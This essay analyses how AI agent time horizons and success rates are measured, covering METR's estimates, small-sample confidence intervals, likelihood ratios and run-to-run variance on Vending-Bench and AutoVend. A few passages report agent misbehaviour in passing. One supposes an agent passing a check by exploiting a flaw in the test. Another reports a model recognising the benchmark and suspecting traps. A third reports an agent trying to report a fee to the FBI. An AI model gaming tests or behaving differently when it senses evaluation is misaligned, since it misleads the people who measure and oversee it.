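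For a model that appears to have been Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes and Moss's marginal figure was about 5 minutes. Barry's result suggests doubling METR's figure, which would give over 80 minutes. Moss conceded that estimates at 80% depend largely on the analyst's starting assumptions. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to rely much on any single estimate.

METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 models in the data, and allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. On task families they had held back, their predictions did better than those from a version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy, although for most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

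The largest changes were to the estimates for older models with 50% horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, some of which moved outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the re-estimate gives no reason to move Opus 4.6 far from 12 hours. The re-estimate matters more for 80% horizons, many of which are between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with task length. In that range, a slight change in an agent's success rate changes its horizon a lot. An increase from 5 to 25 minutes could therefore be a much smaller improvement than an increase from 1 to 5 hours.

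### Two readings of GPT-5

The choice of success rate affected how people interpreted GPT-5 in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reported that METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A commenter there took the 25 minutes as strong evidence against the forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which horizons grow faster and faster. The scenario projected an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025, and the commenter did not expect any model to reach even eight times GPT-5's horizon that year.

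That same month, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of 50% horizons at about 135 days in 2025, down from 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically.

GPT-5 beat the previous best horizons by 25% at both success rates. Those horizons were 1 hour 50 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. The commenter and Greenblatt interpreted the results differently because the commenter compared the 80% figure with a very steep forecast, while Greenblatt compared the 50% figure with past results.

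The commenter was right about 2025. Opus 4.5, which METR added in December, had an 80% horizon of about 42 minutes, roughly a sixth of what the scenario's line required. But growth did accelerate. In the six months between the releases of GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, the best 50% horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 12 hours, doubling every two and a half months. The 80% horizon rose from 25 minutes to about 70, doubling every four months. Both are much faster than the historical doubling time of seven months.

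These doubling times are rough, because METR changed its task suite in between and its estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. The gap between them may come only from the slope fitted to one model. Still, although GPT-5's 80% horizon was good evidence against one particular forecast, it was poor evidence against acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Cotra predicted in January that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, but by early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

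### Benchmark horizons and work inside AI companies

A similar argument arose in November 2026 over much larger differences. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google with 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. The extrapolation for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates as 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam concludes that the well-known charts are badly misleading about what AI can do and how fast it is improving.

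The 26.7-hour figure is converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by having agents do long tasks. The index combines many benchmarks into one score and is not itself tied to human time. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% horizon of 107 hours if β is 1, or about 270 hours if β is 0.6. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable on the suite it used through most of 2026. The comparison therefore tests an extrapolation from METR's results, and that extrapolation may be wrong even if the results are right.

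The largest ratios also compare different models. When Naam matches the models, the gap shrinks to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. About a factor of four therefore came from comparing the best models' extrapolated scores with the internal record of other models.

A factor of 33 is still very large, but differences between the tasks could explain much of it. Work inside a company is often less clearly defined than METR's tasks and harder to score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. This supports Naam's view that benchmarks favour neat problems. The human times probably differ too, because a company estimating how long its own staff would take is presumably thinking of people who know the code, while METR's testers were new to it. If a job takes an insider 20 minutes and a newcomer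 two hours, it is six times as long on METR's scale as on the company's.

A success rate also depends on what counts as success. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Earlier OpenAI data counted some tasks completed with human help as successes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. METR's agents get no such help, so an internal success rate that includes assisted work is not comparable with METR's.

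A mixture of work like this makes an 80% standard very hard to meet. If half of an agent's tasks were training-run checks and half were inference code, it would complete 52% of them at the success rates above. Perfect success on the checks would raise that to only 62.5%. To reach 80%, the agent would have to raise its success on inference code from 25% to at least 60%. An 80% horizon for a company's work as a whole therefore mostly reflects the kind of work agents are worst at.

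Using an 80% success rate makes the internal figures sound worse, but most of the gap would probably remain at 50%. If the 12 minutes and the 46% belong on one METR-type curve, with the two-to-four-hour tasks placed at 2.8 hours, then β is about 0.58, almost the same as METR's slope for Opus 4.6, and the 50% horizon is a little over 2 hours. The model-matched gap for OpenAI at 50% would then be between 12 and 31, depending on the slope of the benchmark curve. This calculation uses only two points.

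Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecast. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests faster growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that it rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, so the odds of success nearly tripled. If β is 1, the horizon grew 2.9-fold in those seven months, and if β is 0.58, it grew sixfold. The doubling time would then be between about 3 and 5 months. This doesn't refute Naam, because the periods differ. People also presumably give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down.

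Naam's comparison is a good reason not to use benchmark horizons to predict how reliably an agent will do a company's work. It is much weaker evidence that progress is slow, and it isn't evidence that agents can't get beyond a certain task length.

### When there is no 80% horizon

One objection that Naam answers is that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Impossible tasks can keep the success rate below 80% at every task length. If a quarter of the tasks of every length that people give an agent are impossible as given, perhaps because it lacks a password or the instructions leave out something essential, it can complete at most 75% of even one-minute tasks and so has no 80% horizon.

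Its 50% horizon can still grow without limit. To complete half of all the tasks, the agent has to complete two thirds of the possible ones. If its 50% horizon on the possible tasks is 12 hours and β is 1, its 50% horizon on all tasks is 6 hours. If the first horizon grows tenfold to 120 hours, the second grows to 60 hours. The 50% horizon will show rapid progress, but someone who tracks only the 80% horizon will see none and may think that agents have hit a ceiling.

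METR's curve always rises towards 100% as tasks get shorter, so it produces an 80% horizon, perhaps of a few minutes or seconds, even if success levels off below 80% and no such horizon exists. METR points out that if broken tasks capped success at 98%, the curve would still produce a 99% horizon, although every model's true figure would be zero. Checking the raw success rate on the shortest tasks before quoting a horizon avoids this mistake. If that rate is below 80%, the next step is to investigate why agents fail ten-minute tasks, which running longer tasks won't explain.

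### Which success rate suits which claim

For tracking progress, 50% is the better choice because it is the easiest level to estimate and depends less on the ends of the curve. The original METR study found nearly the same trend at both levels, with a doubling time of 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%. A 50% rate also suits work where failures do little harm and are easy to detect, such as rebuilding a program that has a full set of tests. Someone who can discard a failed attempt and try again may be happy with an agent that succeeds half the time, or even a fifth of the time. But retrying only helps if another attempt might turn out differently, and GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks near its horizon.

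An 80% standard makes more sense when someone wants to hand over work without checking it closely. Even then, 80% is low, because an agent with that chance of completing each of five jobs completes all five only a third of the time. METR says that some tasks, where mistakes are costly and hard to spot, aren't worth automating below 98%. It can't measure horizons at such levels, because a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. The 80% standard is therefore a compromise. It is too low for much important work, but horizons at that level are already hard to estimate and take more successful runs to establish than 50% horizons.

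An agent with a low 80% horizon may still complete one in five of the tasks that are too long for it to do reliably, so the low horizon is not evidence that it can't do them.

Another option is to require the success rate that people achieve on tasks of the same length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes this and defines the horizon as the longest task at which an agent is more reliable than METR's human testers. It argues that people also fail more often as tasks get longer. The curve fitted to METR's testers gives them about a 22% chance of completing a 16-hour task and, extended much further, about a 3% chance of completing a month-long one. If that is how people perform, it is odd to require 50% or 80% from an agent before calling it human-level. An agent that failed nine out of ten month-long tasks would seem to have reached a limit, but it would still be more reliable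 than people.

By the new measure, GPT-5 was more reliable than the testers on tasks of up to 4.5 hours, about twice its 50% horizon. Across models, this human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

Unfortunately, the human results are poor evidence of what people can do. METR's testers had only weak incentives to finish long tasks. A professional whose job depended on a month-long project would surely succeed more often than 3% of the time. The measure is also very sensitive to this problem. The agent's curve and the human curve cross at the length t for which

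ln t = (β_A × ln h_A − β_H × ln h_H) / (β_A − β_H)

where A stands for the agent and H for the people. When the two slopes are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and t becomes enormous. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 5 hours and a slope of 0.6, and people with a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours. If the human slope is 0.55, the curves cross at 2.8 million hours. If it is 0.4, they cross at 56 hours.

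Measured against METR's testers, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports that the figure would be 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people did about twice as well as the testers on the longest tasks. Human performance is a sensible standard for long work, but using it would require METR or someone else to pay people enough to finish the tasks and to count how many still fail.

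## Working out what a few passes and failures can exclude

An agent that fails three week-long tasks may be unable to do such tasks at all, or it may succeed half the time and have been unlucky. The simplest way to work out which success rates the failures exclude is to treat the runs as independent, each with the same probability p of success. This is most realistic when each run is at a different task, chosen at random from tasks of that length. It overstates the evidence when the runs repeat one task, because Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's runs at the same task agree far more often than independent runs would. It also assumes that no runs have been left out. Relaxing these two assumptions, as a more realistic calculation must, weakens the evidence, so this method gives only the minimum number of runs needed to exclude a given success rate.

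### How many runs it takes

An agent with success rate p fails n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If the rate is 80%, the chance of two failures in two runs is 0.2², or 4%. Statisticians conventionally reject a claim when results at least as unfavourable to it would occur less than 5% of the time if it were true. By that standard, two failures in two runs refute the claim that an agent completes 80% of tasks of that length. Refuting a 50% success rate takes five failures in five runs, which have a 3.1% chance, because four in four have a 6.3% chance. Successes can refute low success rates in the same way, since an agent passes n runs in a row with probability p^n.

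| To show that the true success rate is | If all the runs agree | If one run goes the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | 2 failures in 2 (4.0%) | 3 failures in 4 (2.7%) |
| Below 50% | 5 failures in 5 (3.1%) | 7 failures in 8 (3.5%) |
| Below 20% | 14 failures in 14 (4.4%) | 21 failures in 22 (4.8%) |
| Below 5% | 59 failures in 59 (4.8%) | 92 failures in 93 (just under 5%) |
| Above 50% | 5 successes in 5 (3.1%) | 7 successes in 8 (3.5%) |
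| Above 80% | 14 successes in 14 (4.4%) | 21 successes in 22 (4.8%) |

Each percentage is the chance of a result at least that extreme if the true rate were exactly the one in the first column. It isn't the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand.

A few failures can be strong evidence against an 80% success rate while leaving a 50% rate plausible. An agent that failed all three of its week-long tasks would do so 0.8% of the time if its success rate were 80%, 12.5% of the time if it were 50%, and 51% of the time if it were 20%. The failures are good evidence that the agent can't be relied on to complete week-long tasks. They don't show that its 50% horizon is below a week, and they are very weak evidence that it can't do such tasks at all.

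Establishing reliability is much more expensive. The longest MirrorCode run cost $2,600. At that price, fourteen successes in a row would cost $36,400, and a single failure would raise the requirement to 22 runs. Showing a success rate above 99% takes 299 successes in a row, close to METR's estimate that it would need about 300 tasks per range of lengths to measure a 99% horizon.

It takes as many failures to prove that an agent's 50% horizon is below a week as it takes successes to prove that it is above a week, and three is not enough for either.

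### Intervals for very small samples

A confidence interval gives all the success rates that a result does not exclude. The exact 95% interval, which Clopper and Pearson devised in 1934, leaves out a rate only if, at that rate, there would be less than a 2.5% chance of a result as low as the observed one or lower, or less than a 2.5% chance of one as high or higher. With no successes in n runs, the interval extends from zero to 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 71% for three runs.

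Other methods give different 95% intervals for the same results:

| Successes | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0 to 71% | 0 to 56% | 1 to 60% | 0 to 0% |
| 1 of 3 | 1 to 91% | 6 to 79% | 7 to 81% | −20 to 87% |
| 0 of 5 | 0 to 52% | 0 to 43% | 0 to 46% | 0 to 0% |

The exact interval for the success rate after five failures in five runs just includes 50%, although the earlier test rejected it. The test allowed a 5% chance of error in one direction, while the interval allows 2.5% in each. An analyst who cares only whether the rate is too low can use a one-sided upper limit, which is 45% here, but should choose it before seeing the results.

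The normal approximation, the formula most people learn first, gives an interval of p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed success rate in n runs. It is unreliable when n is small. The formula estimates the spread of possible results from the observed results, so after three failures the margin of error is zero, which implies complete certainty that the agent never succeeds. After one success in three runs, the interval extends down to a success rate of −20%. The formula also assumes a symmetrical bell curve, but three runs can produce only zero, one, two or three successes, and the distribution of those counts is lopsided unless the true success rate is one half.

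In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how often such intervals contain the true success rate by simulating 80,000 evaluations of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, with success rates they had chosen. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. The bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the observed results, also did badly. It can't help after three failures, because every sample it draws will also be all failures.

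Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which corrects the approximation for small samples, or a Bayesian interval. They consider the exact interval too wide for general use. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends Wilson for pass-or-fail data and strongly advises against the bootstrap with fewer than 100 items. But the exact interval is safer for claiming that a particular success rate has been ruled out. After three failures in three runs, the Wilson interval excludes success rates above 56%, yet an agent with a 60% success rate would fail three runs in a row 6.4% of the time.

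The software that accompanies Arawjo's paper reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Few claims about week-long tasks would meet that standard. A minimum of 15 seems too strict here, because the exact calculation is valid for any number of independent runs, and five failures in five runs is useful information. But it is a fair indication of how far most conclusions from long runs are from ordinary statistical practice.

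On MirrorCode's leaderboard, each model attempts each task three times. A model that fails all three attempts scores 0% on that task, but the exact interval extends to 71%, while a model that passes all three scores 100% with an interval that starts at 29%. Because these intervals overlap, even the largest possible difference in scores on one task isn't conclusive. The overall scores are better supported because they combine 30 tasks.

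A report that agents never succeeded at something is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. In METR's November 2026 update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The true rate of useful designs could be as high as 71% if there were three designs, but only 7% if there were fifty. For 20 runs or more, the one-sided upper limit on the success rate after n failures and no successes is about 3/n. Thirty failures in a row therefore put the success rate below about 10%.

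### Why one success can outweigh several failures

When several success rates remain after others have been excluded, a likelihood ratio helps decide between any two of them. It is the probability of the result under one rate divided by its probability under the other.

Suppose an agent's success rate on month-long tasks is either 50% or 5%. A failure has a 95% chance under the lower rate and a 50% chance under the higher one, so one failure favours the lower rate by a factor of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. A success favours the higher rate by a factor of 0.5/0.05, or 10. If the runs are independent, these factors multiply. Three failures favour the lower rate by a factor of about 6.9 and four by about 13, so it takes four failures to outweigh one success.

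One failure is weak evidence that an agent is nearly incapable of month-long tasks, because an agent that can do half of them also fails often. One success is stronger evidence of the higher rate, because a nearly incapable agent would rarely succeed. If the two candidate success rates are 1% and 50%, one success favours 50% by a factor of 50, while one failure favours 1% by a factor of only 1.98. If the lower rate is below 1%, a success favours 50% even more strongly, but a failure still can't favour the lower rate by more than a factor of 2.

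A success is more informative than a failure when testing whether an agent can do a task at all, but less informative when testing whether it does the task reliably. If the question is whether an agent's success rate is 80% or 50%, for example, a failure favours 50% by a factor of 2.5, while a success favours 80% by a factor of only 1.6.

One genuine success refutes a true ceiling, because the chance of success under it is zero, but some recorded successes are mistakes. Suppose an agent that can't do a task still passes one run in fifty, perhaps by exploiting a flaw in the test. A recorded success is then about 25 times as likely if the agent has a 50% success rate as it is under a ceiling. That is strong evidence against a ceiling, but carefully confirming that the success was genuine would make it much stronger.

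One run is far less useful for telling apart two nearby horizons. On a success curve with a β of 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has a 33% chance of completing a 40-hour task, and an agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 50% chance. A success favours the longer horizon by a factor of only 1.5, and a failure favours the shorter one by 1.3. Reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 would take eight successes or eleven failures in a row. With a β of 1, it would take four successes or seven failures. A handful of runs at week-long tasks is therefore too few to tell whether an agent's horizon is a day and a half of work or a week, even though the two would look very different on METR's chart.

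### How prior belief enters

The odds after a run are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Someone who starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the agent's success rate is 5% rather than 50% has odds of about 17 to 1 after one failure, which raises their confidence from 90% to 94%. If the run is a success instead, their odds fall to 9 to 10, and they think the higher rate slightly more likely. People who start with very different odds can still disagree after a few runs. After three failures, someone who started with even odds thinks the higher rate only 13% likely, while someone who started at 10 to 1 in its favour still thinks it 59% likely.

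Bowyer and colleagues start by assuming that every success rate is equally likely, so that the results, rather than the analyst's opinions, determine the interval. They warn that narrower starting assumptions can be arbitrary and can bias the answer. Their advice makes sense for an ordinary benchmark, but for very long tasks, treating every success rate as equally likely is a strong assumption. It implies that, before any runs, we should expect an agent to complete half of all tasks that take a person a year. After one failure, we should still expect it to complete a third of them, which nobody believed of GPT-4.

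A better starting point is what previous models could do. If a new model attempts an 80-hour task, its predecessor's curve of success rate against task length gives a rough prior chance of success, which can be raised to allow for progress. The curve is unreliable at such lengths, so sensible people could still disagree about the prior by a factor of several. It therefore helps to state the likelihood ratio separately, so that readers can see how much the run itself contributes and combine it with their own prior odds.

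### Few relevant tasks in a large benchmark

Even a benchmark with hundreds of tasks can have only a few that help locate an agent's limit, because most may be much too easy or much too hard for it. At the end of 2025, a critic of METR's chart pointed out that the best agents' horizons had been between one and four hours for most of that year, and that the original suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Investors and researchers were drawing conclusions about the pace of AI from those 14 tasks. The critic added that the task descriptions were public and that many of the tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally.

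Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of runs on tasks of one to two hours but none on tasks of two to four hours, and its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes. According to the critic, the longer range had only six tasks. If each task counts as one draw, the exact 95% interval for zero passes in six extends to 46%, so the model's true success rate on tasks of that length may have been well above zero.

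METR ran each agent about eight times per task, so 14 tasks come to more than a hundred runs, but these give less information than runs on a hundred different tasks would. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows that repeating tasks reduces the noise from individual runs but not the uncertainty from differences between tasks. If an agent passed 7 of the 14 tasks and failed the other 7, the exact interval for its success rate would be 23% to 77%. With a β of 1, the horizon would then be uncertain by a factor of about 3 in each direction.

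The criticism goes too far if it means that nothing else affected the horizons. METR's curve uses all the tasks, and those just outside the range also help to locate the 50% point. Very easy tasks help little, though. For a curve of METR's type with a known slope, the information a run provides about the 50% horizon is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of passing. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.02 when p is 98%. METR's suite includes 66 very short software tasks. If an agent passes these 98% of the time, all 66 provide about as much information about its 50% horizon as five tasks that it passes half the time.

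METR partly conceded the point. In January 2026, one of the original study's main authors wrote that the number of tasks had been fine at first but was becoming a problem, because the suite lacked tasks longer than two hours for testing future models. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was then 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

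Later that month, METR enlarged the suite and more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer. By METR's calculation, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from over four times the estimate to 2.3 times. But by early March, the upper end for Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, five and a half times its estimate.

METR calculates these intervals with a bootstrap that resamples groups of related tasks, then tasks, then runs. Arawjo's warning about the bootstrap concerns simple averages, so it may not apply fully to a fitted curve. But the bootstrap can only resample the long tasks METR already has, so it can't reveal whether those tasks are unusually easy for agents.

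### Four tasks and Opus 4.6

In METR's March 2026 analysis, leaving out the suite's 34 public tasks cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, but changed most models' horizons by only 5% to 10%. If horizons double every four months, a 40% cut equals about three months of progress.

The machine-learning research tasks behind the drop belong to a set of five called RE-Bench, according to METR. On four of the five, Opus 4.5 had left room for improvement:

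| Research task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Solving programming-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |

These four tasks make up less than 2% of the suite, but they are among its longer ones, and METR has few other long tasks to balance them. Opus 4.6's higher scores appear to be genuine rather than a result of having seen the solutions. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the research tasks. These tasks also all involve optimising something, and Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at such work in general.

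If so, 12 hours and 7 hours are the same model's horizons on two slightly different mixtures of tasks, either of which a reasonable person could have chosen for the suite. METR's author thinks the difference mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. The original confidence interval was wide enough to include a change of this size, which is a good reason to quote the interval along with the estimate.

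### Differences between models

In response to complaints about its wide error bars, METR says it can establish how models differ better than it can establish how capable any one model is, because all the models attempt the same tasks.

Suppose one agent passes 3 of 10 tasks and another passes 8 of the same 10. The exact intervals for their success rates are 7% to 65% and 44% to 97%, which overlap. But suppose the second agent passed all 3 tasks that the first did, plus 5 more, so that their results differ on only those five. If the agents were equally good, each of the five tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the chance of all five favouring the second agent would be 3.1%, the same as the chance of five successes in five runs at a 50% success rate. This is fairly good evidence that the second agent is better, although its success rate remains very uncertain.

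The METR author says that error bars for comparisons between models are only "a bit smaller", and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Errors cancel in a comparison only to the extent that the models find the same tasks easy, which is clearly not the case for the research tasks. Cotra reports that Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, so Opus 4.6's was about 2.4 times as long with all the tasks included. Without the public tasks, the ratio falls to about 1.4, if leaving them out changed Opus 4.5's figure as little as it changed those of most models. In this case, the difference between two successive models was no better established than the horizon itself.

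The same uncertainty matters much less over longer periods. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released 35 months later, had one of 12 hours, which is 180 times as long. If Opus 4.6's horizon was instead 7 hours 11 minutes, it was still 108 times as long as GPT-4's, and the implied doubling time rises only from about 4.7 months to 5.2.

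## Measuring how much runs of the same model differ

Two runs of the same agent on the same task can end very differently, so a single failure may just be bad luck. Repeating the task helps check this, but a repeat takes about as many resources as an attempt at a new task and is often less informative. How many repeats to run depends on how much runs of the same model differ and how much tasks of the same length differ.

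### How identical starts diverge

A language model writes by choosing each token at random from the likely next ones, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) set it to 0.7 in *Beyond pass@1* so that repeated runs would differ enough to study. Most differences in wording are harmless, but an agent acts on what it writes and builds later steps on earlier ones, so an early difference can change the rest of the run.

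An early mistake can therefore shape a whole run. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find the total of the latest cancelled order on a shopping site. The agent left the orders page for the video games section, came back, and then left for the video games again. On a later visit it found the total, $365.42, but it returned to the video games without reporting it, and the run ended at the 60-step limit.

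The environment also responds to what the agent does. If an agent running a shop orders 40 cans in one run and 60 in another, it will have different stock and cash the next day, and so different decisions to make. Small differences can compound. A business that grows by 1% a day is six times its original size after 180 days, while one that grows by 1.2% a day is more than eight times as large as when it started. Runs should differ less on tasks where the agent can find and undo its early mistakes, such as writing code that it can check with a good set of tests.

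### Breakdowns in Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had each of nine models run a simulated vending machine five times. In each run, the agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, ordered goods from suppliers by email and set its own prices. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, usually 5 to 10 hours of real time, and the score was the agent's final cash plus its unsold stock, valued at cost.

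| | Average | Worst run | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | at least $3,371 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | at least $1,041 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | $883 to $955 |

The figures for the best runs are calculated from the averages, the worst results and the number of runs that made money. Sonnet made money in three of its five runs. The other two must have ended between $476 and $500, so the three profitable runs averaged about $3,375, roughly seven times as much. The standard deviation of its five results was at least 71% of their average. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one good run and four that failed within days without selling anything.

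The person had no prior knowledge of the test and played once, for five hours. Sonnet's average was far higher than the person's result. Flash's average was much lower, although it beat the person in its one good run. Backlund and Petersson acknowledge that comparing worst results is unfair to the models, because each model had five chances to do badly and the person had one. They expect people's results to vary much less, partly because the participant thought bankruptcy very unlikely. That is plausible, but we can't measure how much people's results vary from one attempt.

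Most breakdowns began when a supplier emailed an expected delivery date and the agent assumed, on the morning of that date, that the goods had already arrived. They came later in the day, so its attempt to restock the machine failed. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agent usually got sidetracked instead. In Sonnet's shortest run, it declared the business closed and tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI. In o3-mini's worst run, it typed its tool commands as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none of them had any effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered in one run after it noticed that a delivery email was more recent than its failed attempt to restock.

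The agents' sales don't seem to have stopped because the agents ran out of memory. Each agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, plus any notes it looked up. Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which this window filled with the average day on which sales stopped, and found a correlation of only 0.167 across the nine models. Sonnet's window filled on day 51, but its sales went on until day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, and its window filled on day 32. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one.

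The correlation is weak evidence, because with nine data points its 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75. Haiku's early collapse is better evidence, since it happened before the context window was full, and so a full window can't have caused it. Sonnet's late collapse is harder to interpret. Once the window is full, old messages drop out as new ones arrive, and an agent could lose something important weeks later. The results count against the idea that agents break down simply because their input gets longer, but they don't rule out forgetting as a cause.

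### Steadier results on Vending-Bench 2

The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a full simulated year and scores agents only on the money in the bank at the end. It is also harsher. Agents face adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's write-up, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 ± $1,074 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 ± $2,094 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937 ± $1,181. If the ± figures are standard deviations, they are 7% to 19% of the averages. If they are standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in an average of five runs, the standard deviations are √5 times as large, or 15% to 42% of the averages. Both ranges are well below Sonnet's 71% on the old test. Even if the figures are standard errors, none of GPT-6 Astra's five runs can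 have ended below about $11,200, so none collapsed. The two tests differ, but the models themselves have probably become much steadier.

The remaining variation is large enough to confuse comparisons between similar models. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six runs for each of three new models. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, nearly $2,000 less than the older Opus 5. If the two models were equally good and equally variable, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five, using the narrower reading of the ± figure for Opus 5. Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537, and Andon Labs notes that this was the first time a Grok model had beaten the newest Claude Opus. But when the models competed directly in four more games, Opus 5.5 finished slightly ahead of Grok 4.7.

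Bad luck can't explain how far all of them are from the best possible result. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's average. That figure doesn't come from a person taking the test, but the gap is much larger than the few thousand dollars by which runs vary.

Repeating runs also can't correct for something that affects every run. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth on this benchmark. It recognised the test, recalled details from the original paper, and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. It also placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. If suspicion made it overly cautious in every run, fifty runs would give similar results that all underestimated what the model could do in a real business.

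### Weak agents and erratic agents

An agent can have a low average because it does badly in every run or only in some. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a larger simulated business, with 20 vending machines supplied from one warehouse for 180 simulated days. Each agent started with 40,000 yuan and had three runs. All the runs used the same frozen world and random seed, so differences between an agent's runs came from its own choices and the sales that followed from them.

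For comparison, a rule-based program that reordered stock using standard inventory formulas finished with 211,000 yuan. In the table, money is in thousands of yuan, and the relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the average. The last column gives the range that should contain a fourth run 95% of the time, assuming results follow a bell curve.

| | Average | Relative spread | Runs that beat the program | Range for a fourth run |
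|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 11.0% | 3 of 3 | 140 to 479 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 11.3% | 0 of 3 | 65 to 231 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 20.3% | 0 of 3 | below 0 to 269 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11.0% | 0 of 3 | 47 to 159 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 45.6% | 0 of 3 | below 0 to 299 |

GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program in all three of its runs, and none of the other models' 12 runs did. Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3 have similar averages, but Sonnet was consistently weak while Kimi was erratic. Sonnet's machines stood empty on a quarter of all machine-days, and a fourth run would almost certainly have fallen short too. A fourth Kimi run might have beaten the program.

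For that reason, consistent failure is better evidence of a limit than an equally low average from erratic runs. But it is evidence only about that model in that set-up. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program easily, so the program's score was not an upper limit for agents in general.

The relative spreads depend on whether the starting money is included. Every agent began with 40,000 yuan, a large part of the weaker agents' final totals. If only profit is counted, Kimi's spread rises from 46% to 81%, and the three models at about 11% rise to 13% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 15% for GLM and 18% for Sonnet.

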